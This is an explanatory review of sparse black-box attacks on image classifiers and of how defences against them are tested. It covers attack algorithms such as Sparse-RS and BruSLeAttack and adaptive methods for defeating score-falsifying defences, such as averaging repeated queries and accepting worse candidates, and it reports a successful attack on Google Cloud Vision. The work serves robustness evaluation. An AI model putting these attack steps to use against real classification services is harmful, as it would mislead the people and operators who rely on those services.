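# Defences against sparse black-box attacks on image classifiers, and how they are tested

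## What a sparse black-box attack is and how a defence is scored

A sparse black-box attack makes an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing a small number of its pixels. The attacker cannot see inside the classifier, so they submit an image, read the output, and use it to decide which pixels to change next. Researchers have proposed many defences, from retraining the classifier to falsifying the scores it returns. A defence's measured effectiveness depends on what the attacker is allowed to do and how the tester measures success, so both need exact definitions.

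An image classifier is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. The network computes raw scores, called logits, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the predicted label. Most tests in this field use images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, or from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

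An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) traces the discovery of such examples to papers by Biggio and colleagues and by Szegedy and colleagues, published in 2013 and 2014. The alteration must be small, and its size can be measured in more than one way.

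### A few pixels or all of them

The difference δ is the altered image minus the original. The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any colour value. The l2 norm is its Euclidean length. The l0 norm is the number of pixels that differ by any amount.

A dense attack may change every pixel by a small amount, within a limit on the l-infinity or l2 norm of the change. A sparse attack is limited in the l0 norm, which here is the number of pixels it changes. This limit is the pixel budget, k, and the sparsity is k divided by the number of pixels in the image.

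ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. With a budget of 100 pixels, the sparsity is about 0.2%. The attacker may change those 100 pixels to any colour but must leave the rest unchanged. A dense attacker could change every pixel, but might have to keep each colour value within 16 steps of the original on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Sparse changes are visible because their colours are unrestricted, and they often appear as specks of saturated colour, but as Croce and colleagues point out, they do not alter the content of the picture.

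Budgets for dense and sparse attacks cannot be converted into each other. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) sets each budget at a level where the change should be imperceptible, which is 16/255 for a dense attack called Square Attack and a single pixel for a sparse one. CaiT, a transformer network, had a robustness of 0.500 against Square Attack and 1.000 against the sparse attack. This result does not show that sparse attacks are weak, because one pixel is a very tight budget. Croce and colleagues allow 50 or 150 pixels in their ImageNet tests.

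Some papers apply the l0 limit to colour values instead of pixels. Each colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so 50 changes can fully recolour only 16 pixels. Croce and colleagues treat the two counts as separate threat models that should not be compared directly. Their own sparse attack raised the error rate of VGG, an undefended ImageNet network, to 98.2% when it could change 50 pixels and to 92.8% when it could change 50 colour values.

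### What the attacker sees and what the attacker wants

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can use them to compute how each pixel affects each class score. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attack is score-based if those outputs include the class scores, and decision-based if they include only the predicted label. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, also counts transfer attacks as black-box. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and relies on them to fool the real one, so the search needs no queries to the real model.

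Attackers need far fewer queries when they can see the classifier's scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) puts the number of queries needed to produce an adversarial example at dozens for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for decision-based ones. Because of this gap, *RLGPA* (2026), which proposes a sparse decision-based attack, does not treat score-based methods as a fair baseline for its query counts.

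Attackers also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label and is harder. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) gives an example of a targeted attack that gets a photograph of a minibus classified as "warplane". The attack had to change 80 pixels to fool ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 220 to fool a vision transformer.

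Commercial image recognition fits the score-based case well. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that the white-box assumption is often unrealistic because many models now sit behind cloud interfaces that users can reach only by sending queries. Google's Vision service returns a score between 0 and 1 for the entities it detects, according to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*. For Amazon's Rekognition, AWS's *DetectLabels* gives a sample response to a coastal scene, with scores of 98.4629 for lighthouse, 79.2097 for rock and 75.061 for sea.

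The fit is not perfect, because Rekognition leaves out labels with a confidence below 55% unless the customer lowers the threshold, and the numbers in that sample do not sum to 100. Vo and colleagues had the same difficulty with Google's service, which returned a list of scores that varied in length from image to image and were neither probabilities nor logits. They therefore used the difference between the top label's score and their target label's score. Their sparse attack misled the service on every image in the demonstration, with about 250 changed pixels and at most 5,000 queries per image.

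### The margin

A score-based attacker needs a single number that shows whether a change helped. The usual choice is the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. Write f(x, r) for the score of class r on image x, and y for the true class. Then

margin(x) = f(x, y) − max f(x, r), where r runs over every class except y.

An untargeted attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero, because another class then has the highest score. In a made-up example, a classifier has three classes, and an attacker may change 40 pixels in a picture of a cat.

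| Image submitted | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | cat |
| 40 pixels changed | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.62 − 0.27 = 0.35 | cat |
| A different 40 pixels changed | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.41 − 0.46 = −0.05 | dog |

The second row shows why scores matter. An attacker who sees only labels gets "cat" twice and learns almost nothing from the second query, while one who sees scores learns that the margin has dropped from 0.50 to 0.35 and that these pixel changes are worth keeping. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the standard attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes a changed image, keeps it if the margin is lower than before, and stops when the margin is negative or the queries run out. Attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next image to propose.

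For a targeted attack, the attacker can reverse the formula and subtract the target class's score from the highest score among the other classes. With "fox" as the target, the result is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 for the original image and 0.46 − 0.13 = 0.33 for the last one. The classifier already classifies the cat as a dog, but the targeted attack has not yet succeeded because "fox" does not have the highest score.

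Definitions vary slightly between papers. Javeri and colleagues subtract the second-highest score from the highest, whichever classes these belong to. This equals the margin while the true class has the highest score, but it is never negative, so an attacker who uses it must also check the predicted label.

### Budgets, success rates and accuracy

An attack has a query budget as well as a pixel budget. The query budget, Q, is the number of images the attack may submit before it counts as failed. An untargeted sparse attack on a correctly classified image succeeds if, within Q queries, it finds an image that differs from the original in at most k pixels and has a negative margin. Croce and colleagues set Q at 10,000 on ImageNet; Vo and colleagues use 10,000 for undefended models and 5,000 for defended ones. Fu and colleagues note that an attacker may use several queries to prepare one proposal,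 so a budget of 5,000 queries can allow far fewer than 5,000 search steps.

Testers mainly report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds within both budgets. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

Suppose a tester has ten images and attacks a model with k = 100 and Q = 5,000. The model mislabels two of the images before any attack, so those two need no attack and the clean accuracy is 80%. An untargeted attack succeeds on five of the other eight, after 40, 90, 310, 1,200 and 4,600 queries. The model still labels the remaining three correctly when the query budget runs out. The table gives the results, and those the tester would have obtained by stopping at 1,000 queries.

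| Measure | Q = 5,000 | Q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 5/8 = 62.5% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| Accuracy under attack, all ten images | 3/10 = 30% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Accuracy under attack, the eight correct beforehand | 3/8 = 37.5% | 5/8 = 62.5% |

The same model under the same attack has an accuracy of 30%, 37.5%, 50% or 62.5%, depending on the query budget and on which images are in the test set. The success rate and the accuracy add up to 100% on the eight images but not on all ten, so subtracting a published success rate from 100 may give the wrong accuracy. The subtraction also fails for targeted attacks, because an image can end up with a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose.

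Published work uses both kinds of test set. Croce and colleagues compute success rates on the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, but they also report robust error, the share of all test images that the model gets wrong under attack (70% in the example with Q = 5,000). Vo and colleagues restrict their ImageNet tests to correctly classified images. The choice of test set matters most for defences that make the model less accurate on unaltered images. Vo and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet-50 that others had trained on attacked images. These classify 57.9% and 62.42% of unaltered test images correctly, against 76.15% for the ordinary version. When only correctly classified images are used, all three models start at 100% accuracy, so the results don't show how much accuracy was lost by adding the defence.

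Many papers also report how many queries the attack needed, as an average, a median or both. In the invented example, the five successes took 1,248 queries on average, with a median of 310. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the same attack succeeds less often, but its average over the successes drops to 147. A low query count therefore means little without the success rate. Real query counts are just as skewed. Against undefended VGG with a budget of 150 pixels, Croce and colleagues reached a success rate of 100% with an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

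All these figures describe one attack against one model. An accuracy of 30% under attack means that this attack failed on 30% of the images. A better attack might succeed on some of those, so it matters whether the tester adapted the attack to the defence.

### Where a defence can act

The earlier work reviewed by Fu and colleagues and by Dashtbani and colleagues covers five places where a defender can intervene. During training, the defender can add attacked images so that the model learns to classify them correctly, which is called adversarial training. At the input, the defender can add random noise to each image or mask some of its pixels. The defender can also add noise to the internal features, the values that one layer of the network passes to the next. After the model computes its scores, a post-processing defence can alter them before they reach the user, usually without changing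 the predicted label. Finally, the operator can record queries and flag those that resemble one another as parts of one attack, which is known as stateful detection.

Where a defence acts partly determines how much accuracy it loses and how much protection it gives. Fu and colleagues observe that adding noise to the input can change the label of an unattacked image. A post-processing defence that preserves the predicted label loses no accuracy, but because the label stays the same, it does nothing against an attacker who uses only labels. Both Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the defences they propose.

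## How score-based sparse attacks search for pixels

A sparse attacker must choose which pixels to change and what colour to give each one. There are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to pick 50 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet image. Even if each chosen pixel can take only eight colours, with red, green and blue each fully off or fully on, there are more than 10²¹⁵ possible attacks. Vo and colleagues note that finding the smallest set of pixels that works is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Attackers therefore look for a set that is good enough.

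The gradient is the usual shortcut in problems of this size. It measures how a tiny change to each colour value would affect the margin. A black-box attacker can estimate it by altering the image slightly and comparing the scores. The gradient suits dense attacks because they change each colour value only slightly. But a sparse attack usually pushes a pixel to an extreme colour, and the gradient can be badly wrong about the effect of such a large change.

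*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) found that exact gradients, computed partway through an attack, poorly predicted how much the margin would change if the attacker altered one more pixel. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models built to resist attacks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models. A black-box attacker does not even have the exact gradient. When Croce and colleagues ran PGD₀, a gradient-based sparse attack, with estimated gradients, it succeeded on 49.1% of images against VGG, with 50 pixels and 10,000 queries. Their own attack, Sparse-RS, uses no gradients and succeeded on 97.6%.

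### Early attacks

*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) begins its history of query-based sparse attacks with the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues (2019). This attack uses an evolutionary search, which combines candidate changes from a population and keeps the most effective ones. Vo and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, with 1,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 19.5% of images when changing one pixel and 62.3% when changing five. Their newer attack, BruSLeAttack, reached 27.9% and 86.4%.

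Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2017) used local search, which looks for new pixels near those that have already lowered the true class's score. Croce and colleagues observe that most of these early methods were designed to change as few pixels as possible, with little regard for the number of queries.

CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein published in 2019, tries all eight extreme colours at every pixel, one pixel at a time, to rank the pixels before combining the best ones. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, the ranking takes 8,192 queries. On an ImageNet image it takes 401,408, about 40 times the usual query budget, before the attack tries any combinations. When Croce and colleagues allowed CornerSearch 600,000 queries per image, it raised VGG's error rate to 82.0% on a sample of 100 images, compared with the 98.2% that Sparse-RS reached with 10,000.

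### Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS does not rank the pixels at all. The letters stand for random search, an old method that proposes random changes and keeps those that help. The attack on a budget of k pixels runs as follows:

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each one of the eight extreme colours, also at random.
2. Submit the image and compute the loss, the number that the attack tries to reduce. For an untargeted attack this is the margin. For a targeted attack it is the cross-entropy, which falls as the target class becomes more probable.
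3. Restore some of the changed pixels to their original colours, and replace them with the same number of new pixels in random extreme colours.
4. Submit the new image. If the loss is lower than before, keep the swap. Otherwise go back to the previous set.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

The attack uses its whole pixel budget from the start, since larger changes should cause a misclassification sooner, and it swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search continues. With the settings that Croce and colleagues use for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, and a budget of k = 100 pixels and Q = 10,000 queries, it swaps 15 pixels at a time at first, 6 from query 200, 3 from query 2,000 and 2 from query 6,000. Early on, most of the chosen pixels contribute little, so the attack can replace many of them at once. Later, a large swap would probably discard useful pixels.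 The schedule scales with the query budget, so a run with Q = 1,000 uses different swap sizes from the first 1,000 queries of a run with Q = 10,000.

It may seem surprising that such a crude method works in a space of 10²¹⁵ possibilities. The reason is that a great many of those possibilities are good enough. Croce and colleagues analyse a linear classifier, in which each of d input values has a fixed effect on the score, and a version of the attack that swaps one value at a time. If any k of the m most damaging values will do, the expected number of queries is less than

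(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

An ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values. With k = 150 and, for example, m = 10,000, the bound is about 16,000 queries, while measuring the effect of every value separately would take about 150,000. Neural networks are not linear, and in practice the attack often needs far fewer queries. Against VGG with 50 pixels, it used a mean of 737 queries and a median of 88.

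In 2022, Croce and colleagues reported that Sparse-RS beat even the white-box attacks they tested when the budget counted whole pixels. This is no longer true in general. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares Sparse-RS with a newer white-box attack, sparse projected gradient descent, which was stronger on three of five ImageNet models at 50 pixels. The largest gap was 9.8 percentage points.

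### BruSLeAttack

Sparse-RS does not record failed swaps. If it removes the pixel responsible for most of the attack's effect and then has to restore it, it may try the same removal again a few queries later. BruSLeAttack records which pixels seem to matter and uses that record to choose the next swap.

It also simplifies the choice of colours. Before the attack starts, it generates a random image x′ in which every colour value is either 0 or 1, and this image stays fixed throughout. A binary mask u has one entry for each pixel, with a 1 wherever the attack copies the pixel from x′ into the original image x. The submitted image is

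x̃ = u · x′ + (1 − u) · x.

The mask contains exactly k ones, and the attack searches only over their positions. Each pixel has one possible colour instead of eight, so the number of possible attacks on a set of 50 pixels falls by a factor of 8⁵⁰. Vo and colleagues describe the new search space as eight times smaller, which is correct only for a single pixel.

The random image might contain unhelpful colours, so Vo and colleagues repeated 9,000 targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with ten random images each. With 10 pixels and 500 queries, the overall success rate stayed between 68.14% and 68.66%. Letting the attack choose between two random colours per pixel lowered the success rate from 68.21% to 60.11%. They attribute this to the larger search space, which takes more queries to explore.

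#### The record of useful pixels

BruSLeAttack starts by trying ten random masks and keeping the one with the lowest loss. From then on it stores two counts for each pixel. The count n goes up by one in every round in which the pixel is in the old mask, the new mask or both. The count a goes up by one whenever the attack tries to remove the pixel and the loss fails to fall. From these the attack computes a weight,

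α = α₀ + (a + z) / (n + z) − 1,

where z = 0.01 prevents division by zero. Vo and colleagues set α₀ to 1 for every pixel, because the attacker initially has no reason to prefer one over another. The formula then reduces to α = (a + z) / (n + z), which is roughly the share of rounds in which removing the pixel proved to be a mistake.

The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. The attack uses only the mean of this distribution, and that has a simple form:

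θ = α / (the sum of α over all pixels).

In each round the attack keeps b = ⌈(1 − λ)k⌉ of the k pixels in the mask, where λ is the fraction to replace and the brackets mean rounding up. It draws the pixels to keep with probabilities proportional to θ, so those that have proved their worth tend to stay. It then fills the k − b empty places from outside the mask, with probabilities proportional to θ · M. Here M is the dissimilarity map, the average difference between a pixel's original colour and its colour in the random image:

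M = (|R − R′| + |G − G′| + |B − B′|) / 3.

Replacing a pixel with almost the same colour wastes a place in the mask, and M makes such replacements unlikely. Suppose the random image is pure red, (1, 0, 0), at two positions where the original image has a bluish pixel, (0.2, 0.6, 0.9), and a reddish one, (0.9, 0.1, 0.2). M is 0.77 for the bluish pixel and 0.13 for the reddish one, so with equal weights the attack is almost six times as likely to pick the bluish pixel.

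The attack submits the new image and keeps the new mask only if the loss has fallen. If not, it returns to the old mask and adds one to a for each pixel it had tried to remove. (One printed equation in the paper has the old and new masks the wrong way round here, but the text and the pseudocode agree on this rule.)

As in Sparse-RS, the attack is meant to swap fewer pixels as it proceeds. Vo and colleagues give the fraction to replace in round t as λ₀(t^m₁ + m₂^t), with m₁ = 0.24 and m₂ = 0.997. The fraction would eventually grow under the printed formula, so a minus sign is presumably missing before m₁. With the sign added, an untargeted attack would replace about 60% of its pixels in round 1 and about 7% in round 1,000.

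#### One accepted swap and one rejected swap

In a hypothetical example, an attack is allowed to change three pixels. Its initial mask contains pixels A, B and C, each with n = 1 and a = 0, and the margin is 0.50.

In the first round, the attack replaces C with D. The margin falls to 0.35, so the attack accepts the swap and the mask becomes A, B and D. In the second round, it replaces A with E. The margin rises to 0.44, so the attack rejects the swap and A's count a goes up to 1. The table shows the record after each round, including F, which the attack has never tried.

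| Pixel | n, a after the accepted swap | α | n, a after the rejected swap | α | In the mask at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 0.005 | 3, 1 | 0.336 | yes |
| B | 2, 0 | 0.005 | 3, 0 | 0.003 | yes |
| C | 2, 0 | 0.005 | 2, 0 | 0.005 | no |
| D | 1, 0 | 0.010 | 2, 0 | 0.005 | yes |
| E | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.010 | no |
| F | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | no |

The accepted swap improved the image but gave the attack little information about A and B, and the rejected swap gave it more. When the attack next draws a pixel to keep, it has about a 98% chance of choosing A. Outside the mask, F still has a weight of 1, while C and E have dropped to 0.01 or less, so the attack will mostly propose pixels it hasn't tried yet.

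The record can be wrong. The margin may have risen because E was a bad addition, not because A was valuable, but the rule credits A either way. When a swap involves many pixels, all the removed ones get the same credit. It takes many rounds for the counts to separate the important pixels from those credited by chance.

#### What the record adds

Vo and colleagues tested which part of BruSLeAttack's design made it more successful than Sparse-RS. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 500 pixels and 4,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeded 69.3% of the time and BruSLeAttack 88.6%. When Sparse-RS used the fixed colour image, which shrinks the search space, it succeeded only 67.3% of the time. The smaller search space therefore helped only when combined with a better choice of pixels.

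The dissimilarity map helps mainly when the pixel budget is small. With 100 pixels and 4,000 queries, it raised BruSLeAttack's success rate from 19.6% to 23.6%. Without the map, BruSLeAttack did slightly worse than Sparse-RS, which reached 20.6%. With 300 pixels and 10,000 queries, the map made no difference. BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS also narrows on easier tasks. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer with 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 92.6% of images and Sparse-RS on 92.2%.

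### Attacks published since

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no score-based attack that beats BruSLeAttack under the same conditions. In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues still called BruSLeAttack the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks.

The closest competitor to BruSLeAttack is *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which ranks pixels using the gradients of a substitute model. It then goes down the list, tries eight colour changes at each pixel and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it succeeded on 99.9% of images with an average of 980 queries, compared with 98.0% and 913 queries for BruSLeAttack.

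The comparison favours GreedyPixel because GreedyPixel needs a substitute model, which BruSLeAttack does not, and had no limit on the number of pixels, while Wang and colleagues limited BruSLeAttack to 50. At eight queries per pixel, 980 queries allow GreedyPixel to try about 120 pixels. The result shows that a substitute model can make a pixel-by-pixel search practical on large images, but not that GreedyPixel would win with an equal pixel budget.

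Other recent attacks solve different problems. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) paint thin rectangles over a nominal 1% or 2% of the image (roughly 500 or 1,000 pixels at ImageNet size). They compare this with patch attacks but not with BruSLeAttack. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* also lists a 2024 reinforcement-learning attack by Song and colleagues, who extended it in 2026 to attackers that see only labels.

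Sparse-RS is also still used. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of three attacks, as the current standard for measuring robustness to changed pixels, and Sparse-RS is its only black-box attack. A defence may therefore have been tested against Sparse-RS, BruSLeAttack or both, and a result against the weaker of the two provides less evidence of robustness.

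### What the search needs from the model

Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack use the returned scores only to check whether the attack has succeeded and whether the new candidate has a lower loss than the old one. Neither algorithm uses the size of the difference, so a fall in the margin from 0.50 to 0.49 leads to the same decision as a fall from 0.50 to 0.10. The scores do not have to be probabilities, or even complete, as long as they rank the two candidates correctly.

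This helps to explain why BruSLeAttack could mislead Google Cloud Vision despite the service's partial scores. The demonstration used targeted attacks on only ten images. BruSLeAttack succeeded on all ten, using between 99 and about 3,800 of the 5,000 queries allowed. It took 490 queries to get a mushroom labelled "landscape". Sparse-RS failed on four images according to the paper's main text, but the detailed results list a fifth failure, on a stop sign.

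BruSLeAttack needed fewer queries than Sparse-RS on all ten images, which would be unlikely if the two were equally efficient. But ten images are too few to estimate how often the attack would succeed on the service. Even if they were a random sample, ten successes out of ten would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%.

However, the order of the two losses has to be right. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a simplified example of an image with 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful. The attacker may change 20 pixels and succeeds once ten of them are helpful. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. A search that accepts every proposal can expect at most one success in about 70 million steps. Both searches make proposals without knowing which pixels help, so nearly all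 of the progress comes from knowing which proposals to keep.

Several defences try to corrupt or withhold that knowledge. A single wrong score can do lasting harm to the attack, because both algorithms store the loss of the current candidate and do not measure it again. If random noise makes a poor candidate look excellent, the attack accepts it and then rejects better ones that cannot match the false value. In BruSLeAttack, each of those rejections also wrongly credits the pixels that the rejected candidate would have removed. Both attacks accept a swap only if the loss falls, so neither would accept any if the model returned identical scores for every candidate.

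## Static and adaptive tests of a defence

A sparse attack can fail against a defended model for two reasons. The model may have become robust, so that hardly any change to k pixels would alter its label, or there may be as many successful changes as before but the defence makes them harder to find. A static evaluation runs an existing attack unchanged, and its result often fits both explanations. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies how the defence interferes with the attack and redesigns the attack to get round it.

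The difference between static and adaptive tests matters most for defences that falsify the scores but keep the predicted label. Any image that fools the undefended model also fools the defended one, because both give it the same label. Such a defence removes no adversarial examples, so it can only work by misleading the attack's search.

### What the tester changes

A static test assumes an attacker who does not know about the defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, see no justification for studying such an attacker. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They apply it to black-box attacks too, so the tester should assume that the attacker knows which defence the operator uses.

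The defender may still keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. Random noise drawn anew for each query qualifies if the attacker knows its distribution, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Dashtbani and colleagues test their own defence this way. It multiplies the logits by a random factor, and their attacker knows how the defence works but not which factor it applied to a given query.

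The tester may also need a new loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. It found many evaluations that used an inconsistent loss, so the attack could fail even with a perfect search. The true margin is a consistent loss. If the defence falsifies the scores, however, the margin computed from them may fall when the true margin rises, so the tester needs a loss that still follows the true margin.

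For example, Fu and colleagues describe a randomised version of their post-processing defence, which picks at random between two false margins each time someone submits an image. The larger of the two always falls when the true margin falls. An attacker who knows this can resubmit the image until both values have appeared and then minimise the larger one. Fu and colleagues say that seeing both values takes five queries on average when the two are equally likely, but it takes three, one for the first value and an average of two more for the other. Because of this weakness, they recommend the version without randomness.

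The attacker can also change the rule for accepting a candidate. Under the usual rule, one poor candidate with a falsely low margin can leave the search stuck. To avoid this, the attacker can switch direction after a run of failures or sometimes accept a candidate that looks worse. In one variant that Fu and colleagues tested, the attack accepts a margin higher by d with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% at each step. A margin higher by 1 has a 96% chance of acceptance at the start and, if the attack hasn't reset the temperature, a 45% chance after 1,000 steps.

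This flexibility makes an attack much weaker when there is no trap to escape. Fu and colleagues added it to the dense Square Attack and ran it with 2,500 queries against WideResNet, an undefended ImageNet model. The ordinary Square Attack reduced the model's accuracy on the test images from 100% to 1.6%, while the modified one reduced it only to 58.1%. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence and may be much weaker elsewhere, so a tester should also run the unmodified attack and see which does more damage.

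An adaptive attacker may submit each candidate image several times. To compare this attacker with one who submits each candidate once, a tester can fix either the number of search steps or the total number of queries. Dashtbani and colleagues limited a dense attack to 1,000 steps, so an attacker who used one query per candidate had 1,000 queries and one who used ten had 10,000. The attacker with 10,000 queries did better against every random defence they tested, but this doesn't show whether repeating queries helps when the total is fixed.

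### How adaptive testing became standard

Adaptive testing developed mainly through white-box attacks that follow the gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR, all presented as robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, random or numerically useless. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual attacks could not find them by following the gradient.

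Athalye and colleagues designed a remedy for each case. Where a step in the defence had no useful gradient, they substituted a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. Where the defence was random, they averaged over the randomness. Where a long chain of computation made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem to avoid the chain. These dense, adaptive attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and broke the other partly, reducing it to 55%.

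By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues, with white-box access, still broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences. Their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without checking whether it suited the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one could automate the design of adaptive attacks, although Fu and colleagues cite a 2021 tool by Yao and colleagues that attempts it.

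Much less of this work has dealt with attackers who see only scores. Fu and colleagues write that adaptive attacks in black-box settings "remain largely underexplored", and that the white-box work often neglects the number of queries. Sparse attacks have received even less attention. Dashtbani and colleagues, for instance, tested their defence against a dense averaging attack and an unmodified sparse attack, BruSLeAttack. Neither test shows how the defence would fare against an adaptive sparse attack.

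### Averaging out random noise

The best-known adaptive attack on randomised defences is expectation over transformation (EOT). In the white-box form that Athalye and colleagues use, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws of the defence. A score-based attacker cannot access the gradient, so they submit the same image n times, compute the margin each time, and use the mean margin as the loss.

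Suppose every returned margin is the true margin plus random noise with standard deviation s. If the noise is independent from query to query, the variance of the sum of n margins is ns². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard deviation of the mean is therefore

s / √n.

The attacker wants to know which of two candidates has the lower true margin. Let g be the gap between the true margins, and let the attacker submit each candidate n times. The difference between the two means has a standard deviation of s√(2/n), because both means contain noise. If the noise is normal, the probability of ranking the candidates correctly is

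Φ( g√n / (s√2) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for n gives

n = 2(zs / g)²,

where z is the value at which Φ equals the desired probability. For 95%, z is 1.645.

Take a true gap of 0.01 and a noise level of s = 0.05. With one query per candidate, the attacker ranks the two correctly about 56% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. To reach 95%, they need n = 2 × (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.01)² ≈ 135.3, or 136 queries per candidate. A budget of 10,000 queries then covers only 73 candidates. The cost depends heavily on the gap and on how often the attacker can afford to be wrong:

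| True gap | Correct ordering | Queries per candidate | Candidates tested with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 6 | 1,666 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 36 | 277 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 136 | 73 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 271 | 36 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 542 | 18 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of queries needed for averaging. An attacker limited to 73 candidates would stop short of even the median of 88 that Sparse-RS needed against undefended VGG. Averaging may therefore recover the correct order but leave too few steps for the search.

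One difficult comparison takes 136 queries, but a sensible attacker would not use that many every time. They could stop early when one candidate is clearly better, or accept more mistakes so that they can take more steps. At 100 queries per candidate, a budget of 10,000 would allow 100 steps, not the 500 that Dashtbani and colleagues state.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has measured both candidates equally well. This is not quite true of an attack that stores the average of its current candidate. The attack chose that candidate for its low average, which was probably partly luck, so the stored value tends to be too low. The attacker can correct this by measuring the current candidate again for every comparison. In the example, that would raise the number of queries per comparison to 272 and leave only 36 comparisons.

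Averaging repeated queries does not help the attacker if a defence always returns the same false score for the same image, because the error never changes. Noise that does not average to zero is less of a problem for the attacker. The mean then converges to a value other than the true margin, but the attacker only needs the means to rank the candidates correctly.

### When an unmodified attack is a fair test

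Adversarial training changes the model's weights but does not falsify the scores it returns. The attacker still sees the margin that decides the label, so the search can use it to choose which proposals to keep. If an unmodified attack fails more often against an adversarially trained model, the likely reason is that useful pixel changes have become rarer or harder to reach. Against a defence that falsifies the scores, the same attack may fail only because it uses those false scores to choose proposals.

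Athalye and colleagues believe that adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients. Their dense white-box attacks reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model to 47%, which did not contradict the original claims.

An unmodified black-box attack can make an adversarially trained model look more robust than it is, because the attack may run out of queries before it finds the right pixels. An attacker who has the model's weights can run the same search on a private copy without a query limit, and can also use gradients. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat robustness to white-box attacks as evidence of robustness to black-box ones, but not the other way round.

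Standard test suites combine black-box and white-box attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack, a popular set of four dense attacks that includes the black-box Square Attack and two versions of projected gradient descent. Sparse-AutoAttack likewise combines the black-box Sparse-RS with white-box attacks. A black-box test may be enough to support a claim that a model survives 10,000 queries, but a claim that changing 50 pixels rarely alters the model's label needs a white-box test too.

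Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack's search has failed, including a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one. That sign is less reliable for sparse attacks, because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of large colour changes even without a defence. A more reliable sign is a success rate that does not rise as the limit on the changes loosens, or does not reach 100% when there is no limit. If a sparse attack's success rate levels off below 100% as the pixel budget grows towards the whole image, the attack is at fault, because an attacker who can repaint every pixel can always change the label.

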